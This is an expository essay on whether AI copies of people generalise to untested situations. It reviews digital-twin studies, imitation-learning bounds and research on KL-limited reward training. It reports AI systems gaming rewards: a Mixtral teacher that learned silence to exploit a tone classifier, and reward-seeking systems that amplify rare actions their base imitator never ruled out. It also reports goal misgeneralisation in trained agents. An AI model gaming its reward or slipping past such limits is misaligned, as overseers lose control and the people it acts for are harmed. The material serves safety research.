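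Researchers would like to use twins to reduce the number of participants they need, but $\rho_T$ limits how far they can do so. Even unlimited twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by a fraction of at most about $\rho_T^2$. Making up for a 10 per cent shortfall in participants would therefore require $\rho_T^2 > 0.1$, or a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached this. A single answer in a single experiment is noisy, and people might not predict their own answers very well either, but that doesn't make the twins better substitutes for people.

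Wang and colleagues also tried an easier case, in which Americans said how they thought the opposing party saw them, so a person's own party was directly relevant. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The average error in estimating the gaps between what each party believed and what the other party reported fell by nearly half, from 44.8 points to 23.3. In this comparison, at least, the newer model was much better at describing the groups but only slightly better at distinguishing the people in them.

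### Carrying over a way of interpreting things

Survey answers may be the wrong material for a copy. Gulaya tried to capture how a person interprets events and then test whether this carries over to unseen ones. He took 14 autobiographies, by writers from Saint Augustine to Zitkala-Ša, and split each in half. His software used one half to produce a document of about 5,000 words on how the writer tends to reason and react. He used the other half to write questions about what the writer thought or did in situations the software had not seen. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered the questions, and five language models scored its answers from 1 to 5 against the writer's own account.

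For the nine writers the model knew least about, the document raised the average score by 0.68 points compared with having no information. Adding a list of facts from the book increased the gain to 0.89, and supplying the full text of the half-book instead produced a gain of 0.91. The document therefore provided three-quarters of the full text's benefit at about 1/25 of its length.

The scores were still low. On Gulaya's scale, 2 means a wrong prediction, 3 means the right domain but the wrong outcome, and 4 means the general direction is correct. Those nine writers all started at 2.0 or below, so a gain of 0.89 leaves their average under 3.

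Part of the gain may also come from answering more often, because a refusal scores 1, less than a wrong prediction. The model hedged or refused in 41 per cent of its responses when it had no information, and in fewer than 1 per cent when it had the document and the facts. Being more willing to answer without being more accurate is harmless in a copy that only makes predictions, but it would be a step backwards in one with authority to pay invoices.

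As a control, Gulaya gave the model a randomly assigned document about somebody else. The right writer's document raised scores by 0.35, and the randomly assigned one raised them by 0.15. The difference of 0.20 is the best evidence in the study that something specific to the person carried over. It is encouraging but small, and it comes from a developer testing his own software with language models as judges. Both halves of an autobiography also show the same person looking back on one life and presenting it to readers. A copy could reproduce that self-portrait and still fail to predict how the writer would behave when nobody was going to read about it.

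### Centaur and people in general

The best evidence of transfer concerns people in general. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language model fine-tuned to predict what participants in psychology experiments will choose. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the model's training data covers more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Wang and colleagues, who are sceptical of digital twins, cite it as improving predictions for both held-out participants and new experiments.

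Predicting the choices of held-out participants, whose data were not used in training, shows that Centaur has learned regularities that many people share. Predicting behaviour in a new experiment is harder because the task changes too, and success there is evidence that a system trained only to reproduce behaviour can be right about situations it never saw. But the new situations were still psychology experiments, and neither test measures how well Centaur predicts one person who moves from a familiar kind of situation to an unfamiliar one.

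Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, although the Centaur twins could have combined what Centaur had learned about people with a record of the individual. They suggest that the Llama model underneath Centaur, the way they formatted the questions or the novelty of the material may explain the result, but they don't determine which.

Most published criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but objects that the model offers no theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of the two-step task, in which a participant's first choice affects which second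 choice becomes available. Some people plan ahead, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of these strategies, but it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

Binz and colleagues see great potential for Centaur to guide the development of theories, even though it is not itself a theory. A blunter reply, which *Not Even Wrong* anticipates, is that predicting behaviour without any cognitive mechanism is an achievement in its own right. For someone who just wants predictions, that seems correct. The lack of an explicit mechanism also doesn't prove that training produced nothing equivalent inside the model. But the critics' point matters in practice, because if nobody knows why the predictions are right, the only reason to trust them on a new kind of task is that they were right on other new tasks. It's hard to say how similar those tasks have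 to be.

### Long conversations and chains of action

A copy that runs for a long time can also end up in situations unlike its source material. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven language models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as planning a trip to Lyon or giving a recipe for shortbread. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers asked the model the same test questions, with the conversation so far still in its prompt.

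The models lost their characters gradually, and faster when handling ordinary requests. For comparison, Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran every conversation again with the plain model, which had no character assigned. As the conversations went on, the models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards the plain model's. The number of word patterns that distinguished the character from the plain model fell by 41 per cent. Larger models also lost some of their characters, but less than smaller ones did.

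Sometimes this looked like an improvement. At the start of a conversation, a model playing Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully. After 102 rounds, it refused. Most people would prefer the refusal, but it was out of character for Lestat.

The study used fictional characters and relied mostly on a language model to grade the replies. Its full conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in a large collection of real ones, so many users would never see the whole effect. But a copy that processes invoices all day might show it, and the models lost their characters fastest in that kind of task. A test in a fresh conversation would measure the copy when it is most faithful.

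A copy's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar situations, as when the treasurer's copy approves one vague invoice and then receives more of them. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (2025) introduced BehaviorChain, a set of 1,001 sequences from fiction and biography, each with 10 to 20 situations and what the person did in them. At each step, the model must recognise or produce the person's next action. Early errors made later predictions worse.

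BehaviorChain's characters come from books, some of which the models may have read, so its scores could even overstate the models' ability. The test format also matters. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on social media posts, private messages and novels. GPT-5 picked the person's real reply from four options 71 per cent of the time. When it had to write the reply itself, a judging model preferred its version to three decoys only 48.5 per cent of the time. The two tasks are not quite the same, but a copy acting for someone usually has to come up with the action itself, which may be much harder than recognising a good one in a list.

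### Two kinds of drift

Some copies in these studies drifted toward the answers of an average person, and others toward the answers their base model would give anyway. A single answer often doesn't show which has happened. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7, people's trust in strangers averages 4, the base model answers 6 when given no information about anyone, and a wary treasurer answers 2. If her copy answers 4, it may be giving the average person's answer, or it may be halfway between the treasurer's answer and the base model's.

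Copies of many people can separate these possibilities. As a simplification, write the copy's answer for person $i$ as a blend of the person's own answer $y_i$, the human average $\bar{y}$, and the base model's answer $m$:

$$\hat{y}_i = a\,y_i + b\,\bar{y} + c\,m, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

The copies' average answer is $\bar{y} + c\,(m - \bar{y})$. Drift towards the average person, measured by $b$, therefore doesn't change the group average, but drift towards the base model does. In the example, copies that all give the average person's answer will average 4, and copies halfway to the base model will average 5. The spread of the copies' answers is $a$ times the spread of people's answers, so both kinds of drift reduce it. A tester needs the originals' answers, to calculate their average and spread, and the answers the base model gives without personal information. The test works only on questions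 where $m$ and $\bar{y}$ differ.

By this standard, the twins tested by Peng and colleagues were at least drifting towards the base model. Their group averages differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The reduced spread is harder to interpret, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should guess near the average to keep the expected error low. Some bunching is therefore sensible in a prediction, but it becomes a fault when the copy has to act as that person. Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide more direct evidence of drift towards the base model, since they measured the distance to it. In the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, low error on openness could have come from guessing near the average or from the base model, so they compared the models with both a population and a model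 that had no posts.

The two kinds of drift need different remedies. Real people's answers to the new question can correct a shift towards the base model. In the study of political parties, Wang and colleagues used 25 people's answers to cut the gap between GPT-4.1-mini's estimates and the original survey's results from 47 points to 15, and 500 people's answers to cut it to 4 or less. But this correction moves all the copies together and adds nothing about any one person. The charity could ask fifty other treasurers what they would do with the director's £40,000 invoice and learn whether its copy is laxer than treasurers in general, but it still wouldn't know what its own treasurer would do.

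## What matching tests prove about untested situations

The charity could test its copy on the treasurer's own decisions instead of other people's. Suppose the copy agrees with her on every payment in a random held-out test. The strength of this result as evidence about future payments depends on how similar those payments are to past ones, and on what the charity is willing to assume about the copy.

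### Clean tests and rare situations

Write $p$ for the chance that the copy and the treasurer disagree about a payment drawn at random from a distribution $D$, so that $p = 1 - M(D)$. If the tests are independent draws from $D$ and the copy stays the same throughout, it gets through $n$ tests without a disagreement with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

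Statisticians call this limit of $3/n$ the rule of three. A copy that disagreed more often than this would disagree at least once in 95 per cent of test sets of that size. After 1,000 clean tests, the charity can put the disagreement rate below 0.3 per cent, which still allows 15 wrong decisions in the next 5,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A single disagreement raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. The bound is useful because it needs no assumptions about how the copy works.

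The bound applies only if the later payments also come from $D$. Suppose the copy is always wrong about one class of payment, which makes up 0.05 per cent of $D$. It passes all 3,000 tests with probability $0.9995^{3000} \approx 0.22$. The bound still holds, because the copy's disagreement rate on $D$ is below 0.1 per cent. But if fraudsters discover the fault and half of later payments fall in that class, the copy will be wrong about half of them.

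Payments like the crooked director's were rarer still, at one in 20,000. A copy that would approve them passes 1,000 random tests 95 per cent of the time. The charity would need to test about 60,000 random payments to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

A clean test still limits the disagreement rate when use differs mildly from the test. If no kind of payment is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in $D$, the disagreement rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in $D$, and the limit becomes $3k/n$. With 3,000 tests and $k = 2$, that is 0.2 per cent. In the fraud example, $k = 0.5/0.0005 = 1{,}000$ and the limit is 100 per cent, which gives the charity no information. If use includes a kind of payment that never occurs in $D$, no finite $k$ exists.

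Testing the copy directly on the troublesome class of situations requires far fewer tests, since a copy that is always wrong about that class fails the first one. But testers can do this only if they know the class exists.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The sampling bound treats each payment as a separate draw, but a copy's decisions affect what it sees next. Suppose its disagreement rate is 0.1 per cent on the payments the treasurer would have faced. If payments don't influence one another, it should make 0.1 mistakes in 100 payments. Now suppose instead that the first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets everything wrong from then on. The expected number of mistakes is then

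$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9,$$

and over 200 payments it is about 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this is roughly as bad as it gets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the imitator errs at a step, measured on the states its expert visits, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

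$$J(\pi_c) \le J(\pi_o) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. The imitator has gone off course at some point with probability at most $T\epsilon$, and going off course can cost at most $T$. For 100 payments and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the extra cost is at most 10. There are problems in which the cost really does grow with the square of the length, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming something more.

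The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a copy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the copy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

DAgger was tested on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person steering as the expert. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the copy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so an ordinary imitator often got stuck when it walked right up to one, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger did much better because, once the copy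 had got stuck, the expert's answers showed it how to get free.

For DAgger, the extra cost is roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states the copy itself visits, and $u$ is the most one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always correct a mistake at a cost of 3, an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 100 payments adds about 0.3, compared with up to 10 under the earlier bound. If a mistake is irreversible, as sending £40,000 abroad may be, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

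Work since 2024 has complicated the long-standing interpretation of these results, which was that learning from recordings alone leads to compounding errors and that asking the expert fixes the problem.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic penalty. They considered training with log loss, the standard method for language models, which penalises a copy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They also looked at whole sequences instead of single steps. Until two deterministic policies first disagree, they visit the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Errors on the copy's own states therefore need no separate allowance. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state and her policy is among the candidates $\Pi$ that the learner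 considers, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\pi_o) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is now a cost again, $R$ is the most that a whole sequence can cost, and $n$ is the number of complete sequences in the data. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 recorded sequences limit the expected loss to a tenth of $R$. The length of the sequences doesn't appear in the formula, although a longer sequence may have more to lose and a larger $R$. Foster and colleagues also showed that, under these assumptions, asking the expert can't improve on this in general. It can still help when each step needs its own separately learned rule.

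These conditions suit one AI system copying another of the same design, but they fit a copy of a person badly. Three later papers examine what happens when similar conditions do not hold.

The copy may be unable to represent its original, perhaps because it is a smaller model or lacks information that its original used. The treasurer's copy has this limitation if she hears gossip about consultancies and it sees only invoices. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that error amplification returns in such cases. Even if the best available copy is close to the original, training that adds up a loss at each step can select a copy whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length. Every objective of this form has the problem, including those used in methods like DAgger. Other methods avoid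 the problem in principle but need impractical amounts of computation.

The original may also be inconsistent. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model an expert who follows her real policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise acts from some source of noise. The learner aims to match what she would do without these slips. If it has only recordings, the number of sequences it needs grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the sequence length. If she slips one time in 20, that factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. Only 0.6 per cent of her 100-step sequences contain no slip, so the recordings hardly ever show where a long run of correct decisions leads. When the learner can ask her about states it has reached itself, the number grows only polynomially with $H$. Asking a noisy teacher also worked much better than using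 recordings alone in experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems. People are noisy too. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces in a physical movement, a smooth and deterministic imitator can make exponentially larger errors in use than on the expert's data. This can happen even in systems where disturbances normally die away. The demonstrations may be consistent with two different ways the system could respond, and a correction that steadies it in one case destabilises it in the other. Planning several actions at once can avoid the problem, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. If the system itself is unstable,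 no method that learns only from recordings avoids the problem in general.

Developers have also returned to DAgger for language models that act over many steps. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software faults, with a larger model as the teacher. Teacher and student took turns acting, with the teacher acting less often over time but supplying the label at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the students solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent, 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points more than with the best alternative training. On a held-out set of 100 tasks, the gains were only one and three tasks. These scores count solved issues, so they don't show whether the students learned to act more like their teacher.

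Whether asking helps therefore depends on the original and the copy, but all these results concern situations that arise as the copy acts in a fixed environment. DAgger could teach the treasurer's copy to handle the vague invoices that its own leniency encouraged. But if every director is honest during training, the crooked director's payment will never come up, however many rounds are run.

### Different goals that produce the same behaviour

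If the copy had the treasurer's goal, the missing case might not matter. But inferring that goal from her decisions is harder than it looks. The table gives the reward for making a payment under three possible goals. The reward for refusing is 0 under all three.

| Payment | In the records? | Goal: what the board would endorse | Goal: the right signature | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed and signed | Yes | +1 | +1 | 0 |
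| Not endorsed, not signed | Yes | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Not endorsed, but signed | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Endorsed, but not signed | No | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two goals differ only in the last two rows, which the records don't contain. The final column also fits the records, because someone who gains nothing either way has no reason to act differently from the records.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, even if an observer knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in every state that never came up. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives, with a preference for simple rewards. That is a reasonable way to break ties, but it relies on an assumption about goals that the behaviour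 doesn't support.

They assumed that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, dropped that assumption and treated behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. The treasurer's decisions fit the goal of protecting the charity combined with a competent planner. They fit equally well the goal of ruining it combined with a planner that always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. (In the table, reversing every sign and picking the lower reward gives the same decisions.) Armstrong and Mindermann showed that perverse explanations like this can be about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour, so choosing the simplest one doesn't reliably rule them out. We reject the perverse account of the treasurer because of what we already believe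 about people, and a system that had only her decisions would have to get those beliefs from somewhere else.

Inconsistency can help here, oddly enough. Suppose the treasurer chooses between two options with odds that depend on how much better one is:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{first})}{\Pr(\text{second})} = e^{\beta(r_1 - r_2)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, choosing the first option 73 per cent of the time implies a difference in reward of 1, and choosing it 95 per cent of the time implies a difference of about 2.9. Because she sometimes chooses the other option, we can estimate how strongly she prefers the first, which we couldn't do if she always chose it. The estimate is valid only if the formula describes her choices correctly.

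Skalse and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that even if a person's choices follow this formula and we know exactly how often they make each one, some ambiguity about what they value remains. One kind is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose the treasurer can pay a supplier by bank transfer, which arrives 90 per cent of the time, or by a slower method worth 7 to her for certain. A transfer has an expected value of 9 if she values it at 10 when it arrives and 0 when it doesn't, or if she only wants to have sent it and values that at 9. Either way, she will choose each method, and lapse, equally often. If the bank's reliability then falls to 50 per cent, the transfer is worth 5 to her if she wants the money to arrive, and she should switch to the slower method, but it is still worth 9 if she only wants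 to have sent it.

In the same example, watching her under both levels of reliability could solve the problem. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such lapse-prone choices, observed in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that her goal stays the same and that the observer knows her exact choice probabilities, knows how she turns rewards into choices, and can describe the environments correctly.

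How much variation an observer needs depends on what else they assume. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a payment have always gone together, so the records contain only 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations. If the treasurer's rule depends on exactly one of the ten, the observer can find it with four well-chosen payments, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining candidates. If her rule could depend on the features in any way, the observer has to try all 1,022 remaining combinations. Real goals presumably lie between these extremes. The observer could also have left out the feature that matters, and then varying these ten won't reveal it.

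None of this shows that a copy will learn the wrong goal. Training may favour some goals over others that fit the data equally well, and researchers have trained systems that learned the wrong one.

### Why a careful imitator allows for acts its original would never take

A cautious developer might respond to this ambiguity by keeping several explanations instead of choosing one. A Bayesian imitator does this by assigning a weight to each of several candidate policies and adjusting each weight according to how well that policy predicts the original's behavior. The imitator's own policy is the weighted average of the candidate policies.

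Suppose the imitator gives the endorsement rule a weight of 0.9 and the signature rule 0.1. Both rules predict every routine decision perfectly, so those decisions never change the weights. When the crooked director's payment arrives, the imitator approves it with probability 0.1, though the treasurer would never approve it. Nothing the imitator has seen rules out approval, so the mismatch doesn't come from bad reasoning.

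Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine what happens when a developer uses such an imitator to keep a more powerful system in check. Developers often train a language model to earn reward, while limiting how far it can move from a base model that only predicts text. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

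which is large if $P$ often does things that $Q$ makes very unlikely. The title describes the principle, with the base model standing in for "I". But the base model is only an imitation of the people whom the developer trusts, and KL divergence depends on the order in which one takes the two distributions.

Cohen and colleagues show this with an example that has only two outcomes. Say that the original never takes some bad action and the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time. Then

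$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.01, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator} \,\|\, \text{original}) = \infty.$$

The first quantity averages over the original's actions. Since the original never takes the bad action, the imitator's 1 per cent chance of taking it raises this quantity only slightly. The second quantity is infinite because it includes an infinite term for any action that the imitator sometimes takes and the original never does. Training on the original's behaviour makes only the first quantity small. A third system that behaves exactly like the imitator, including taking the bad action 1 per cent of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the original.

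Training an imitator for reward can make a bad action much more common. If the imitator takes the action 1 per cent of the time and training rewards it highly, the trained system may come to take it every time. Its KL divergence from the imitator would then be $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$ nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms), which a limit of 5 nats would allow. No finite limit would allow it if divergence were measured from the original, because the original never takes the action. Selection can have a similar effect without any training. If a developer has the imitator produce 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 contains the bad action.

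Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal Bayesian imitator, more data pushes that 1 per cent towards zero extremely slowly, if at all. Their imitator considers every policy that a computer program could carry out and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. For any program that has predicted well so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward. If the extra code takes $\Delta$ bits, this second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. The data can't change that ratio, because the two have made the same predictions.

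When the event happens, the reward-seeking system can therefore switch to the new behaviour for a one-off penalty of about $\Delta$ bits. If the addition were 20 bits long, the imitator would give the switch about one chance in a million, and the penalty for exploiting it would be about 14 nats. (A real addition would be longer, since it has to include a search for actions that earn high reward.) Further training data helps only by using up the events that are easy to describe, which it does more slowly than any computable rate. So a long history of familiar payments doesn't protect the charity the first time something simple and new happens.

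Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, is a worse measure to limit. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If the limit is 0.05, a system can take a disastrous action 5 per cent of the time even when the base policy is a perfect copy of somebody who never would. A KL limit at least rules out anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

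Another experiment used two copies of Mixtral, an open language model. One played a student, and the other was trained to play a teacher. The teacher was rewarded more when an automatic classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. Over a whole conversation, the teacher could diverge from the untrained model by at most 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing because its silence encouraged the student to stay silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher even changed its line spacing to fit more empty exchanges into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average divergence per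 word gives little assurance against this behaviour. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the one with 20 nats in 89 per cent of comparisons, and to the one with 10 nats in 85 per cent.

Ten nats is enough to turn something the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence less often than that, which is plausible, though they didn't measure it. The experiment supports the part of their argument that says a system trained for reward can find and amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test the ideal imitator, which nobody can build, and Mixtral imitates text in general rather than one person. The harm also came from the search for reward, so a copy that simply samples from its predictions would very rarely go silent in this way.

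### An imitator that asks for help

The Bayesian imitator's trouble is that it acts on disagreements between its candidates when it could find out who is right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already described one that asks. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidate policies by weight and keeps a leading group. A candidate belongs to the group if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
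2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any candidate in the group gives to that action.
3. It acts with those probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to hand the decision to the original, and learns from her choice.

If the two rules have weights 0.9 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, both are in the leading group. They agree on a routine payment, so the imitator acts alone. On the crooked director's payment, the signature rule gives refusal a probability of 0, and the other rule gives approval a probability of 0. The minimum probability for each action is therefore 0, so the imitator is certain to ask. The treasurer refuses, which eliminates the signature rule.

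As long as the original's true policy stays in the leading group, the imitator can't choose any action by itself with a higher probability than she would. The true policy stays there forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight, which is about 99 per cent in the example. Cohen and colleagues then prove that events that would be sufficiently unlikely with the original in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, while requests for help become rarer over time. Unusually for this field, they don't assume that the environment ever restarts, so the result covers cases where there is only one chance to get something right. This makes it very relevant to rare, high-stakes decisions.

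One example uses an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate policies, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 490 times per run, and no client left. The test was gentle because nobody needed a restaurant on most steps and the true policy was always among the candidates.

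The approach also fixes the limit on reward-seeking systems. Because the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the original does, a system within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the original. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend in the later paper using the imitator as the base policy. The reward-seeking system would then also need to be able to stop and ask, since it may have no permitted action left.

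The guarantee holds only if the true policy is among the candidates, which is doubtful for a person. The developer also has to set $\alpha$ well below the true policy's starting weight without knowing that weight. A very low $\alpha$ is safer but lets more candidates into the leading group, which produces more requests for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Developers could train several models and have the system ask for help when the models disagree, but this protects the charity only if at least one model is right about the case in question.

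The numbers in the proofs are also much weaker than the toy example suggests. The bound on requests for help is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $w = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 77 million. The theorem would therefore allow the copy to ask about every one of its first 77 million payments, although with only two candidate rules it would actually ask once. With the same figures, keeping a bad event below 1 per cent over 1,000 payments requires the event's probability under the treasurer to start with more than 85,000 zeros after the decimal point. The guarantee is useful at this scale only for things that she would never do at all.

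The original also has to remain available, because the requests become rarer but may never stop. Finally, the result about unlikely events assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the original or the copy chose it. That assumption fails if, for example, a fraudster sends different invoices once she knows that a copy is approving them.

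## Experiments on trained models

To find out which of the failures that proofs show are possible actually happen, researchers train a system and test it in situations that its training left out. They have an advantage over anyone who studies copies of people. If they chose the reward, they know which goal the system was meant to learn. If they are copying another model, they can run the original in any situation, as often as they like. The charity couldn't ask its treasurer to rule on 60,000 invented payments, but a researcher can put 60,000 questions to a teacher model and see where the student's answers differ.

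### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

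This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The reward was correct throughout, but going for the coin and going right had earned the same points on every training level, just as the endorsement rule and the signature rule produced the same 5,000 payment decisions.

Counting coins would have partly hidden the problem, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, a standard trained agent got the moved coin on 59.1 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it on 55.5 per cent, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a stricter check. The researchers attributed a low score to goal misgeneralisation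 only after confirming that the agent still did well where the intended and unintended goals agreed, and that it scored well on the unintended goal where they differed.

Even in a game this simple, Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to work out what the agent was pursuing. It might have been heading right or heading for the wall that the coin used to lie beside. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the acting part during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing the coin had no discernible effect on them. One training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the intended goal within one system, so there may be no single answer to which goal the agent "really"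 had.

Placing the coin at random on just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random levels reduced it further. For the charity, 2 per cent would mean 100 out of 5,000 payments on which the signature and the board's wishes conflicted.

However, variety helps only if it makes pursuing the wrong goal fail. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, presumably because this still brought it close to the cheese. A charity that added 100 payments with slightly smudged signatures would have the same problem.

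Training material sometimes leaves open which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way such systems learn.

### Following a bad guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training, an expert that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to imitate the expert by following it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this guide too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe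 the penalties as it received them. The original paper on this agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent would repeat a wrong route even after the guide had left.

When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down instead of giving it a bad guide, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was also a failure, but a much less harmful one, because the stuck agent lost nothing. The bad guide did more damage because the agent was still good at following.

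A copy of the treasurer might learn something similar from records in which she always took the auditor's advice. She might have taken it because the auditor was careful and honest, but the records would fit unconditional obedience equally well. If the copy learned unconditional obedience and the auditor was dishonest, it would make worse decisions than it would by guessing.

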